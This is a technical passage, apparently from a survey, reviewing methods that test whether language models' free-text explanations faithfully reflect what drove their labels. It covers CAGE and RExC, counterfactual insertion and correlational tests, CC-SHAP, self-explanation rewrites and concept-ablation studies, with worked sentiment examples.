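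CAGE, the system in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, adds written explanations to multiple-choice questions before BERT answers them. A language model trained on crowd workers' explanations writes each explanation from only the question and the possible answers. These explanations raised BERT's accuracy on the development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%. But BERT also receives the question, so any particular explanation may have had no effect on the answer.

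Even an explanation that determines the answer can be uninformative. BERT was right 84.5% of the time when it received the crowd workers' explanations and the possible answers but not the question. The workers knew the correct answer, and 58% of their explanations contain it, so BERT could often have copied it. Similarly, the classifier imagined earlier writes "the reviewer is pleased" and then derives the label from that sentence.

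RExC, the system in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, breaks the process into more steps:

1. A network selects a few words from the input. For a pair of sentences about men in a bicycle race and people riding bikes, it selects "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes".
2. A knowledge module based on COMET, the generator of commonsense inferences from the sarcasm study, produces statements about the selected words.
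3. Another selector keeps the most relevant statements, such as "bicycle race requires bikes" and "men are people".
4. A language model turns these statements into an explanation.
5. A final layer computes the label, which here is that one sentence follows from the other.

This system's design does not guarantee faithful explanations, although it appears to. The last two steps also receive the original input, so the label can depend on a word that appears in neither the selection nor the explanation. The steps also exchange vectors instead of words, and the vector that the final layer receives from the explanation generator may contain information missing from the sentence that people read.

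The evidence that RExC depends on its commonsense statements is hard to interpret. When its developers, Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, removed the selected statements and retrained the system, accuracy on sentence inference fell by 49 percentage points, compared with 14 when they removed randomly chosen statements. But a version with no knowledge and no word selection scored 92.2%, against 92.9% for the full system. It is unclear why retraining without the selected statements lowers accuracy so much if a system can do this well without any.

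### Whether the label and the explanation fail together

Majumder and colleagues also ran two checks that they took from *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020).

The first test is whether the label and the explanation depend on the same input words. A program uses gradients to find the words that most affect the label, removes the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and measures how much the explanation's usefulness falls. This usefulness, called simulatability, is the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the input. The program then removes the words that most affect the explanation and measures the fall in the classifier's accuracy. In RExC, both kinds of removal lowered these measures more than removing random words did.

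For the second check, the researchers added random noise to the vectors that represent the input. They wanted the label and the explanation to stay stable up to the same noise level. On sentence inference, both broke down when the noise variance rose above about 25.

A faithful system should pass both checks. If "Spielberg" determines a review's label but removing the name wouldn't change the explanation, the explanation can't reflect the name's effect on the label. Similarly, if noise changes the label from positive to negative but the explanation remains favorable to the film, it can't accurately explain both labels.

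But an unfaithful system can pass them too. The first check shows which words influence the explanation, not whether the explanation mentions them. Suppose "Spielberg" makes the classifier choose "positive" and also makes the explanation generator write "gripping films are exciting", because human explanations for reviews of his films often praised the suspense. Removing the name would affect both outputs, so the system would pass, but readers wouldn't learn from the explanation that the name mattered. The noise check is even weaker, because enough noise makes any text unrecognisable, and two networks that use quite different words could therefore fail at about the same noise level.

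Models based on T5, a language model that turns one text into another, passed both checks on commonsense questions and sentence inference. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* describes this as a necessary sanity check, not proof of faithfulness. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank add that the original checks only loosely defined how similar the two outputs had to be, which may have made them easier to pass.

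### Inserting a word that changes the label

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested the content of explanations by editing the input. Their program inserts a word or short phrase and looks for cases where the label changes. The new explanation should then mention the insertion, since the system gave a different label without it. If it doesn't, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

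In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model labels the relation neutral because not all men are tall. When the program changes the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model labels it a contradiction, which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the colour.

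The insertions came from two sources. One was a random choice of adjectives and adverbs, and the other was a network trained to suggest words that would lead to a different label. Atanasova and colleagues tested four versions of T5, which differed in whether one model produced both the label and the explanation and in whether the explanation was based on the label. The ranges below cover all four, with both sources of insertions combined:

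| Dataset | Texts whose label an insertion changed | Share of these with an explanation that omitted it | Share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence inference) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

No version was consistently more faithful than the others. An author checked 800 cases by hand and found no explanation that paraphrased the inserted word, so the high failure rates aren't due to synonyms.

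The percentages don't measure the share of explanations that are unfaithful. The program tries several insertions in each text, and Atanasova and colleagues note that trying more would probably uncover more failures. The program also tests the explanation of the edited text, not the original, and some edited texts are strange, such as "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes".

Another objection is that an explanation can't list every reason for a label, so one that omits the inserted word may still give another true reason. Atanasova and colleagues accept this, and also acknowledge that an insertion might change the label indirectly, by changing how the model treats the rest of the text. Still, someone who wants to know why a review got one label and not the other needs to know about the word that changed the label.

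A sentiment classifier might call "A dull film" negative and "A dull Spielberg film" positive, and explain the second label by saying that films are entertaining. The test would catch this if it inserted "Spielberg", but the random version inserts only adjectives and adverbs. Sentiment also legitimately depends heavily on adjectives, so if inserting "awful" makes a review negative, most systems' explanations will probably mention it. A system could therefore do well on the random version even if its explanations leave out its reliance on names.

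### Turning the explanation into a new input

Atanasova and colleagues' other test checks free-text explanations for sufficiency. It turns the explanation into an input for which the model should still give the same label.

For example, a model had to choose which of two sentences defies common sense, "Giraffes have long necks" or "Monkeys have long necks". It correctly chose the second, and its explanation was "Monkeys have short necks". The researchers then replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation. The model now chose "Monkeys have short necks" as the sentence that defies common sense, and its explanation was "Monkeys have long necks". Either the model didn't use the fact it had cited, or it used the fact only in the original context.

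This test found failures in 23–40% of the ComVE examples and 8–10% of all e-SNLI examples, but the researchers could build a new input for fewer than half of the e-SNLI examples.

The test would be easy to run on sentiment classifiers, but too easy to pass. "Gripping films are exciting" contains favourable words, so almost any sentiment classifier would label it positive, even one that had based its label for the original review on the film's director.

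### An explanation that repeats everything

A model can get a perfect score on the insertion test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Such an explanation always contains the inserted word, but it doesn't show which words mattered.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* and proposed a test that also penalises mentions of unimportant words. They also objected to counting only changes of label. An insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% may change the predicted label, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is far larger.

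Their correlational counterfactual test therefore measures the size of each effect. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of label x before and after the insertion, the impact is

I = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all labels

With two sentiment labels, this is just the change in the probability of "positive". The mention score M is 1 if the explanation contains the inserted word and 0 otherwise. The test result is the correlation between the two over many insertions:

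CCT = Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √( Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)² · Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)² )

Here Ī and M̄ are the averages. The result is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship, and negative if explanations tend to mention the less important words.

Suppose a classifier gives "A gripping film from Spielberg" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and we insert four different words before "film". The table gives invented results for three systems that share this classifier but explain its labels differently:

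| Inserted word | New probability of "positive" | Impact | System A mentions it | System B mentions it | System C repeats the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointless | 0.30 | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes |
| foreign | 0.40 | 0.50 | yes | no | yes |
| recent | 0.80 | 0.10 | no | yes | yes |
| second | 0.90 | 0.00 | no | no | yes |

The average impact is 0.30. For system A, the numerator is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.50 and the denominator is √(0.26 · 1) ≈ 0.51, so the correlation is 0.98. System B doesn't mention "foreign" and mentions "recent" instead, which lowers the correlation to 0.20. For system C, M never varies, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, which in practice counts as zero. The original test counts only "pointless" and "foreign", the two insertions that change the label, so it would give both A and C a perfect score.

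### Results of the correlational test

Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models, on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA. ECQA consists of commonsense questions with longer human explanations than CoS-E. The prompts contained 20 examples with human explanations for the models to imitate. These are the results for the smallest and largest models when they gave the label first and explained it afterwards:

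| Dataset | Omitted after a label change, 7B | Omitted after a label change, 70B | CCT, 7B | CCT, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 32.5% | 29.3% | 0.245 | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 30.4% | 24.1% | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 81.3% | 70.0% | 0.040 | 0.172 |

Explanations on ECQA are the most faithful under the original test, but the largest model's explanations are least faithful on ECQA under the correlational test. The results differ because explanations on ECQA tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention the inserted word whether or not it mattered. This is a milder form of what system C does.

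The best correlation, 0.411, is well above zero but far from 1. On sentence inference, when the large model's explanation mentions a word, that is some, but not strong, evidence that the word mattered.

The test also doesn't take into account how the explanation uses the word. In one case, adding "joyous" to a sentence about four horses greatly reduced the model's probability that "The horses are scrawny" was neutral. The model explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. This explanation counts in the model's favour because it mentions "joyous", even though joyous horses can be scrawny.

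This is a serious gap for commonsense explanations. If a system explained the effect of the planted word "umbrella" by saying that umbrellas give protection, it would get full credit for mentioning the word, even though the reason is false. The insertion tests can therefore support the first link of a commonsense explanation, from the text to the cited word, but not the later links.

### Longer explanations and larger models

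Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) later extended the test to 75 language models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*. They first simplified the measure by recording only whether the label changed, as in the original test, but kept the correlation. This version, called phi-CCT, doesn't need the model's probabilities, which companies often keep private, and it accounted for 92% of the variation in the full measure.

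They also found a weakness in both versions. The score depends on how often the insertions change the label. A system that mentions 80% of the words that change the label and 20% of those that don't gets a phi-CCT of 0.60 if half of all insertions change the label. It gets 0.17 if only 1.4% do, as happened with one large model on ComVE. When so few insertions change the label, mentioning an unimportant word lowers the score far more than leaving out an important one, so models can raise their scores by writing shorter explanations. Differences between datasets, including those in the table above, may partly reflect this.

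Their alternative, F-AUROC, measures how well explanations identify important words. The researchers ask for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and record the shares of important and unimportant insertions that the model mentions at each length. The score is the area under the curve that plots one share against the other. It runs from 0.5, when explanations mention both kinds equally often, to 1, and it doesn't depend on how often insertions matter.

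Larger models in the same family got higher scores, and scores rose with accuracy. Siegel and colleagues do not conclude that scale alone will solve the problem. On ordinary commonsense tasks, an accurate model probably relies on much the same things people would cite, so an explanation can be faithful just because it is sensible. The harder cases are those in which the model relies on something people would disapprove of. A harmless example is a model that labels a film review by the director's name, and a high average score on ordinary reviews would be little evidence that its explanations are faithful in such cases.

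*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a related method that would work better for names. It changes the value of a concept in a question instead of inserting a word, then compares the concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations imply that the concept influenced it. For film reviews, this could mean changing the director from Spielberg to someone else.

### Consistent outputs and inner workings

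Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that tests of outputs measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, applies to all of these tests. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could produce a label with one set of weights and an explanation with another, and the two could still agree on every test because the model had learned what sort of explanation usually accompanies a label.

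This is a strong objection to treating a pass as proof, but a less convincing reason to dismiss a failure. If adding "foreign" changes a label and the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation has left out something that affected the label, whatever happened inside the network. If the only claim in an explanation is that a certain word affected the label, changing the word tests that claim directly. The objection matters most when an explanation describes steps of reasoning, as commonsense explanations usually do.

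Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which they consider a small step closer to the model's inner workings. It uses Shapley values to compare what influenced the label with what influenced the explanation:

1. Calculate the Shapley value φ of each input word for the label, and divide it by the sum of the absolute values, so that the sizes of the resulting ratios add up to 1.
2. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the results for each input word.
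3. Compare the two lists of ratios using the cosine, which is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose only two words of the Spielberg review matter. For the label, "gripping" has a Shapley value of 0.03 and "Spielberg" 0.45, so their ratios are 0.06 and 0.94. The CC-SHAP score is about 0.3 if the ratios for the explanation are 0.80 and 0.20, and almost 1 if they are 0.10 and 0.90.

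The measure needs no edited sentences or search for synonyms, but it has the same weakness as RExC's first check. If "Spielberg" influences both the label and the explanation "gripping films are exciting", the score is high even though the explanation doesn't mention the name. Faithful explanations can also score lower than they should. For example, "Positive, because it is a Spielberg film" depends partly on the word "film", which may have no effect on the label.

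### Measures that disagree

Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP and several existing tests to 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results varied widely. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of the explanations from one version of Llama 2 passed, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored either 0% or 100% on each of the five tests of reasoning written before the answer. Its answers mostly stayed the same after the researchers' edits, and an unchanged answer always passes some of these tests and always fails the others.

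CC-SHAP scores were mostly close to zero, between about −0.2 and 0.35. Models trained to chat tended to score higher than the versions without this training, but scores had no clear relationship with model size. This differs from the result for 75 models, perhaps because that study had far more data (20,000 insertions per dataset) and measured something different. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) notes that a model can do well when researchers compare insertions with mentions and still use different input words for its answer and its explanation. It extends Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison to tens of thousands of examples by replacing Shapley values with LIME, which is faster.

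Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness measures to choose which of a model's explanations to include as examples in its prompts. These measures also often disagreed about which explanations were faithful. Choosing the highest-scoring explanations improved accuracy slightly on average but reduced it for some tasks and models.

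### Testing the measures on cases with a known answer

When measures of faithfulness disagree, at least one may be wrong, but researchers can't tell which unless they already know which explanations are faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defined a score for the measures themselves, called diagnosticity, which is the probability that a measure rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. With free-text explanations, it is hard to find pairs where the more faithful one is known.

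Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by giving copies of a model different false facts. For example, one copy is given the fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful and "Rihanna is a lawyer" is unfaithful. In most of the experiments, they put the false fact in the prompt and use a program to write both explanations.

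They tested two language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on four tasks. These are the diagnosticity scores for measures of explanations given after the answer, with Qwen's score first:

| Measure | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
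| Counterfactual insertion | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Choosing at random would give 0.5, so the insertion test seems to do far worse than chance. But this is mostly a matter of scoring. A measure gets credit only if it gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score:

D = (number of pairs with F(faithful) > F(unfaithful)) / (number of pairs)

The insertion test returns only pass or fail. Neither "Rihanna is a researcher" nor "Rihanna is a lawyer" is likely to contain a randomly inserted adverb, so they will nearly always get the same result. Ties count as errors, so a measure that tied on every pair would score 0, whereas with half credit for ties it would score 0.5. The zeros therefore show that the test couldn't distinguish these explanations, not that it rated the unfaithful ones higher.

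Other results support this reading. One test replaces a model's written reasoning with dots and measures the effect on the answer. On fact-checking with Qwen, the test's diagnosticity was 0.008 when the measure was only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it was the change in probability, which rarely produces ties. Zaman and Srivastava recommend continuous measures for this reason. They didn't test Siegel and colleagues' correlation, which describes a whole set of explanations and so can't be used to choose between two explanations of one answer.

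CC-SHAP's results are more worrying because its scores are continuous, so they can't be explained the same way. Its highest and lowest scores, 0.898 and 0.345, are both for analogies, where a separate check suggested that the model often hadn't absorbed the false facts. If so, the supposedly faithful explanations may not have been faithful. On the other three tasks, CC-SHAP scored between 0.466 and 0.560, which is close to chance.

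Zaman and Srivastava's tasks don't include sentiment, but a researcher could build a similar test for it with a planted cue. The researcher could train one classifier to rely on "umbrella" and another to rely on "gripping", then give both a review containing both words. Both classifiers should label the review positive, but an explanation that cites "umbrella" would be faithful only to the first. A faithfulness measure that didn't score this explanation higher for the first classifier would be of little use for judging commonsense explanations.

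### Wrong answers

Researchers can also test the measures against human judgement, though people can't see a model's inner process either. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used reasoning that human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful to the answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, automatic measures scored 0.63 to 0.67 when the model's answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, none did detectably better than chance. Guessing that the reasoning was unfaithful whenever the answer was wrong scored 0.696, which matched or beat every measure, because 69% of the reasoning that annotators marked as unfaithful came with wrong answers.

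A language model judge did better, scoring 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. But agreement with annotators isn't quite the same as detecting unfaithfulness, because people may be more suspicious of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, even if it accurately describes how the model reached that answer.

### Training a model to mention what influenced it

If the tests can detect omissions, developers might also use them to train models to explain themselves better. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted either a random word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into the input. The model got a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. They balanced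 the two cases so that the model couldn't earn a high reward by always or never mentioning the insertion.

On new examples with random words, phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With hints, it reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. The improvement carried over to other question datasets and didn't come from the models copying more of the prompt. However, their explanations got shorter, especially when they left out the insertion, which could make them less informative in other ways.

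Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answers, and they didn't update these records as the model changed. Part of the gain in score may therefore have come from the model's answers drifting towards the old records rather than from better explanations. They didn't measure this drift or whether training made the answers less accurate.

The training also transferred poorly between kinds of influence. Llama trained on random words scored only 0.178 on hints, with no comparable effect for Qwen or in the opposite direction. A sentiment model trained to mention influential adjectives might therefore still omit the director's name.

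## Asking language models to explain their own sentiment labels

A language model can label a review and then explain the label when asked. This explanation deserves more trust than one from a separate commonsense module only if the model used information about how it reached the label when it wrote the explanation. The same model produced both the label and the explanation, but it may not have used that information.

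### Two sources for the same reason

Suppose a language model labels "A gripping film from Spielberg" positive, mainly because of the director's name. When we ask why, the model processes the review, the label and our question, and generates a likely continuation. Its training data contained many film reviews and arguments in which people justify praise by calling a film gripping, not by saying that they associate its director with good films. The model can therefore write "because the film is gripping" without any information about what influenced its label, just as it could if someone else had assigned the label.

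*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that real introspection is unlikely, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no access to information about that process. This may be slightly too strong, since the vectors the network computed for the review are still available when it writes an explanation in the same conversation. The model could in principle have learned to report on them, but ordinary training does little to encourage this.

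A model that judges reviews much as people do may not need the ability to report how it computed a label, because general knowledge of reviews will usually supply the right reason. That knowledge would not supply the right reason for a label that depends on a director's name.

### One review and three kinds of explanation

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, devised a check that needs only a model's written answers. In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful", complains that it seems to be set in America and that Ned has an Irish accent, and ends by calling it the worst film in a long time. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 labelled the review negative.

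The researchers then asked the model for an explanation in one of three forms: a list of the most important words, which a program replaced with a marker for missing text; a copy of the review with those words blanked out by the model itself; or a version of the review edited as little as possible to make the sentiment positive. The model then labelled the altered review in a fresh session, where it could also answer "neutral" or "unknown". A list or a redaction passes if the model can no longer identify the sentiment, and a rewrite passes if the label becomes positive.

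| Form | What Llama 2 produced | New label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of words | "awful" and "worst" | negative | fail |
| Redaction | Blanked out the name Kelly, "America" and "Irish" | negative | fail |
| Rewrite | A new review that calls the film thrilling | positive | pass |

The redaction is clearly a bad explanation, since it left "awful" and "worst" in place. The list's failure is less serious. Those two words may well have influenced the label most, but the complaints about America and the accent were enough to keep the label negative without them. The list failed because the researchers had asked for words whose removal would make the sentiment impossible to determine, which is a demanding standard when a review makes the same point several times.

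Llama 2 also passed without following the request for few edits. It wrote a glowing review that almost any sentiment classifier would call positive, so we learn very little from the pass about which parts of the original made it negative.

### What a fresh session controls for

If the model labelled the rewritten review in the same conversation, it could answer "positive" just because someone had asked it for a positive version. A fresh session doesn't include that request, so the new label has to come from the rewritten review.

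But both answers may rely on general knowledge, which the model still has in a fresh session. In the published examples, Madsen and colleagues requested even the explanation in a separate session, with no record of the model's label. By default, they asked which words were most important for determining the sentiment, which is a question about the review rather than the model.

They also tried prompts that asked how "you" or "a human" would judge the review. Llama 2 listed "awful" and "worst" in every case, and across the experiments changing the wording had little effect on the pass rate. We would expect this if the model answers from general knowledge of reviews, but it isn't proof, because a model that judged reviews as people do would also give the same answer to both questions.

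### Pass rates from 2024 to 2026

Madsen and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon, and Mistral 7B on IMDB film reviews, two sets of reading questions, and sentence pairs for inference. On the reviews, the most faithful form of explanation was rewrites for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon. The larger Llama 2 did well with word lists on sentence inference and one set of questions, but not on reviews. They concluded that self-explanations can't be trusted in general, because a form that works for one model and task may fail for another.

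They counted only texts that the model had labelled correctly. They asked the model to rewrite each text to fit the opposite of the correct label, so a mislabelled review could have passed unchanged. This precaution was reasonable, but it excluded the incorrect labels, which most need explaining.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, avoided the problem by requesting the opposite of the model's own label. They tested rewrites on ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which are now about two years old. Every model got the request both in a new conversation and in the same one as the original label. In a third version, the model first listed the words that had caused its label and then changed only those. The table gives the percentage of film reviews whose label changed, for seven of the models:

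| Model | New conversation | Same conversation | Words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA 8B | 79.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 |
| LLaMA 70B | 82.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 75.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 93.5 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 |

Larger models did much better, with each doubling in size associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points across the sentiment and sentence inference tasks. The very low rates for the smallest models may partly reflect poor classification, since a model that classifies nearly every review as positive will rarely change its label.

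A changed label shows that the new words were strong enough to reverse it, but not that the words they replaced had produced it. If our imaginary model changed the Spielberg review to "A dull film from Spielberg", the label might stay positive, and the check would correctly show that the explanation was unfaithful. If it wrote "A dull, lifeless waste of time from Spielberg", the label might become negative even though the name had produced the original one. Small edits are therefore more informative, and the edits in this study weren't always small. When asked in a new conversation, LLaMA 70B changed the equivalent of 12% of the text, or roughly 90 words of an average review in this collection.

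Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of the edits fell within passages that people had marked as evidence for the sentiment. Listing the words first usually raised this share, but it changed fewer labels than asking in the same conversation did. They infer that a prompt can make explanations look more human without making them more faithful. Their results support the first part of this claim well, but support the second part less well on film reviews, where six of the ten models changed more labels when they listed the words first than when they got the plain request in a new conversation.

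They also take the rise in overlap with human evidence as models get larger as a sign that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. But a model that relied on Spielberg's name and faithfully edited it would score lower on this measure, because few people would mark a name as evidence.

### Training models on one-word explanations

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tried to improve self-explanations by building examples from a model's own behaviour. They used two sizes of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2, on three tasks: classifying tweets by sentiment, classifying news items by topic, and sentence inference.

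For each text, a program masks the words one at a time, as in the deletion tests described earlier. It then picks the most influential word, the one whose absence most lowers the probability of the predicted label.

In "I hate waking up early", the most influential word is probably "hate". A program uses this word to create three explanations: the word alone, the sentence with "hate" masked, and the sentence with "hate" changed to "love". Doi and colleagues trained a separate copy of Tulu-2 on each form. Each copy saw about 50,000 explanations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples so that it wouldn't lose its other abilities.

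To score the result, they had each model label and explain about 5,000 new texts. A program edited each text according to the explanation, and the model labelled the edited text in a separate session. The score is the percentage of labels that changed, leaving out explanations that broke the rules, for example by naming two words. These are the scores on tweets:

| Form of explanation | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
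|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 12.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Mask the word | 10.2 | 27.1 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Change the word | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.3 | 59.5 |

Across all three tasks, 15 of 18 scores rose and three fell. Training the models on the correct labels instead of explanations usually made little difference or lowered the scores.

A score of 30% for naming a word is close to the best that this form of explanation could achieve. When Doi and colleagues checked the examples they had built for tweets, masking the most influential word changed the label in only 34.2% of cases for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger. With two labels, if masking any single word changes the label, masking the most influential one does too. So for about two-thirds of the tweets, masking any one word would not change the label, and no explanation that only named or masked one word could have passed.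 Explanations that replace a word can do better, because the new word can itself favour the opposite label.

The gains partly carried over to longer explanations. When the models could name as many words as they liked, the score on tweets rose from 21.6% to 45.1% for the smaller model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the larger. Removing more words changes more labels, but the trained models still did better when Doi and colleagues compared lists of the same length. There was no such consistent gain for masking and changing words.

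Training to name words also transferred best to other tasks. After this training on tweets, the larger model gained 7.2 points on sentence inference and 4.4 on news topics. Training to mask or change words transferred poorly between tasks. Transfer between the three forms was better. For example, a model trained only to name words in tweets also improved at masking and changing them.

Doi and colleagues looked at which words appeared in the successful explanations to see whether the model had merely learned a fixed trick. The words included "not", "hate" and "love" for tweets, and "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news. They suggest that this may reflect a general ability to give faithful explanations. But the model may instead have become better at using general knowledge to guess which kinds of words usually decide a label. Training a copy of the model on the words that influenced a different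 model could test this. If the copy's score rose just as much, the original training probably hadn't taught the model anything about itself.

### Agreement with a different classifier

Another approach compares a language model's explanation with the words that matter to a simpler classifier, whose calculations anyone can read. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, which labelled and explained 25,000 IMDB reviews and got 96.5% of the labels right. The main reference model was a weighted sum of words, much like the word-count classifier in the first section. For a word f in a review x, its contribution to a label c is

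contribution = TFIDF(f, x) · β

where β is the word's learned weight for that label, and TFIDF is a word count adjusted so that words found in many reviews count less. For each review, Patil took the five words that most supported the label and the five that most contradicted it, and checked how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation:

| DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
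|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |

Patil calls this pattern support-contra asymmetry. It was stronger in news topics and in short descriptions of things such as films and companies.

The asymmetry doesn't show that explanations of wrong labels are less faithful. In the detailed procedure, "supporting" words are those that support the simple classifier's label. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a favourable review negative, and the simple classifier correctly labels it positive. If DeepSeek-R1 explains its label by citing the review's few negative words, these count as contradicting words. But they are also the words most likely to have misled DeepSeek-R1, so perfectly faithful explanations could produce the same asymmetry.

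DeepSeek-R1 and the simple classifier may reach the same label for different reasons. If DeepSeek-R1 relied on "Spielberg", the classifier relied on "gripping", and the explanation cited "gripping", the explanation would match the classifier but not DeepSeek-R1. An explanation that omitted "Spielberg" would score lower if the classifier relied on the name, even if DeepSeek-R1 had ignored it. Patil acknowledges that the measure compares explanations with external evidence and doesn't measure faithfulness directly.

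Another experiment, on news topics, tested whether the simple classifier's words affect DeepSeek-R1's labels. The model's accuracy was 84.8% when Patil removed the supporting words, 85.4% when he removed random words, and 87.7% when he removed the contradicting words. About 7.3% of the labels differed between the first two conditions. The words evidently have some influence, but most articles got the same label whether Patil removed the supporting words or random ones.

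### Looking for the cited concept inside the model

All these checks depend on what the model writes. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, tested whether the concepts named in an explanation affect the network's internal calculations. For classification, their method works as follows:

1. The model labels a text and then explains its answer. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, identifies which concepts from a fixed list the explanation gives as reasons.
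2. For each concept, a program takes the vectors that the network computes at the end of each text. It averages them over texts that contain the concept, and subtracts the average over texts that don't. The result, v, is a direction that represents the concept.
3. The program removes more and more of the concept from the vector h for the text in question, replacing h with h − λv as λ goes from 0 to 1. It records the probability p of the original label at each step and fits a straight line, p = β₀ + β₁λ.

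If removing the concept makes the label less likely, the concept was helping to produce it. (The published formula counts concepts with a positive slope, which would literally mean the opposite, so the sign is presumably an error.) A slope that isn't statistically significant counts as no effect. The faithfulness score is the share of the named concepts found to help produce the label.

The tests used news topics and four types of legal clause, not sentiment. These are the average scores in per cent, for labels that the models got right and wrong:

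| Model | News, right | News, wrong | Legal, right | Legal, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 54.6 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 40.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 96.0 | 92.3 | 56.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 74.0 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 31.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6 | 84.1 | 94.8 | 84.4 |

Explanations of correct labels scored higher in six of the eight comparisons. The largest model never had the highest score, unlike in the study of rewritten reviews.

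The method requires someone to choose the concepts in advance and label which texts contain them. It also assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the network and that the second language model reads the explanations correctly. Bhan and colleagues kept only texts whose concepts a simple detector could find in at least one layer.

A high score can be hard to interpret even when these assumptions hold. The calculation uses only 11 values of λ from one smooth change to one text, so a tiny but steady fall in probability could be statistically significant. The main results also don't show how often concepts the explanation did not name would have passed, and 96% would mean little if nearly every concept on the list did.

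Concepts that occur mostly with one label are a particular problem. The list for news includes "sports events" and "athletic competitions", which occur mostly in sports articles. The direction for either one probably represents little more than "this is a sports article", so removing it would lower the probability of "sport" whatever the network had relied on. In film reviews, the direction for "excitement" might similarly be close to the direction for praise in general. The explanation "positive, because gripping films are exciting" would then pass the test even if the network had inferred praise from Spielberg's name.

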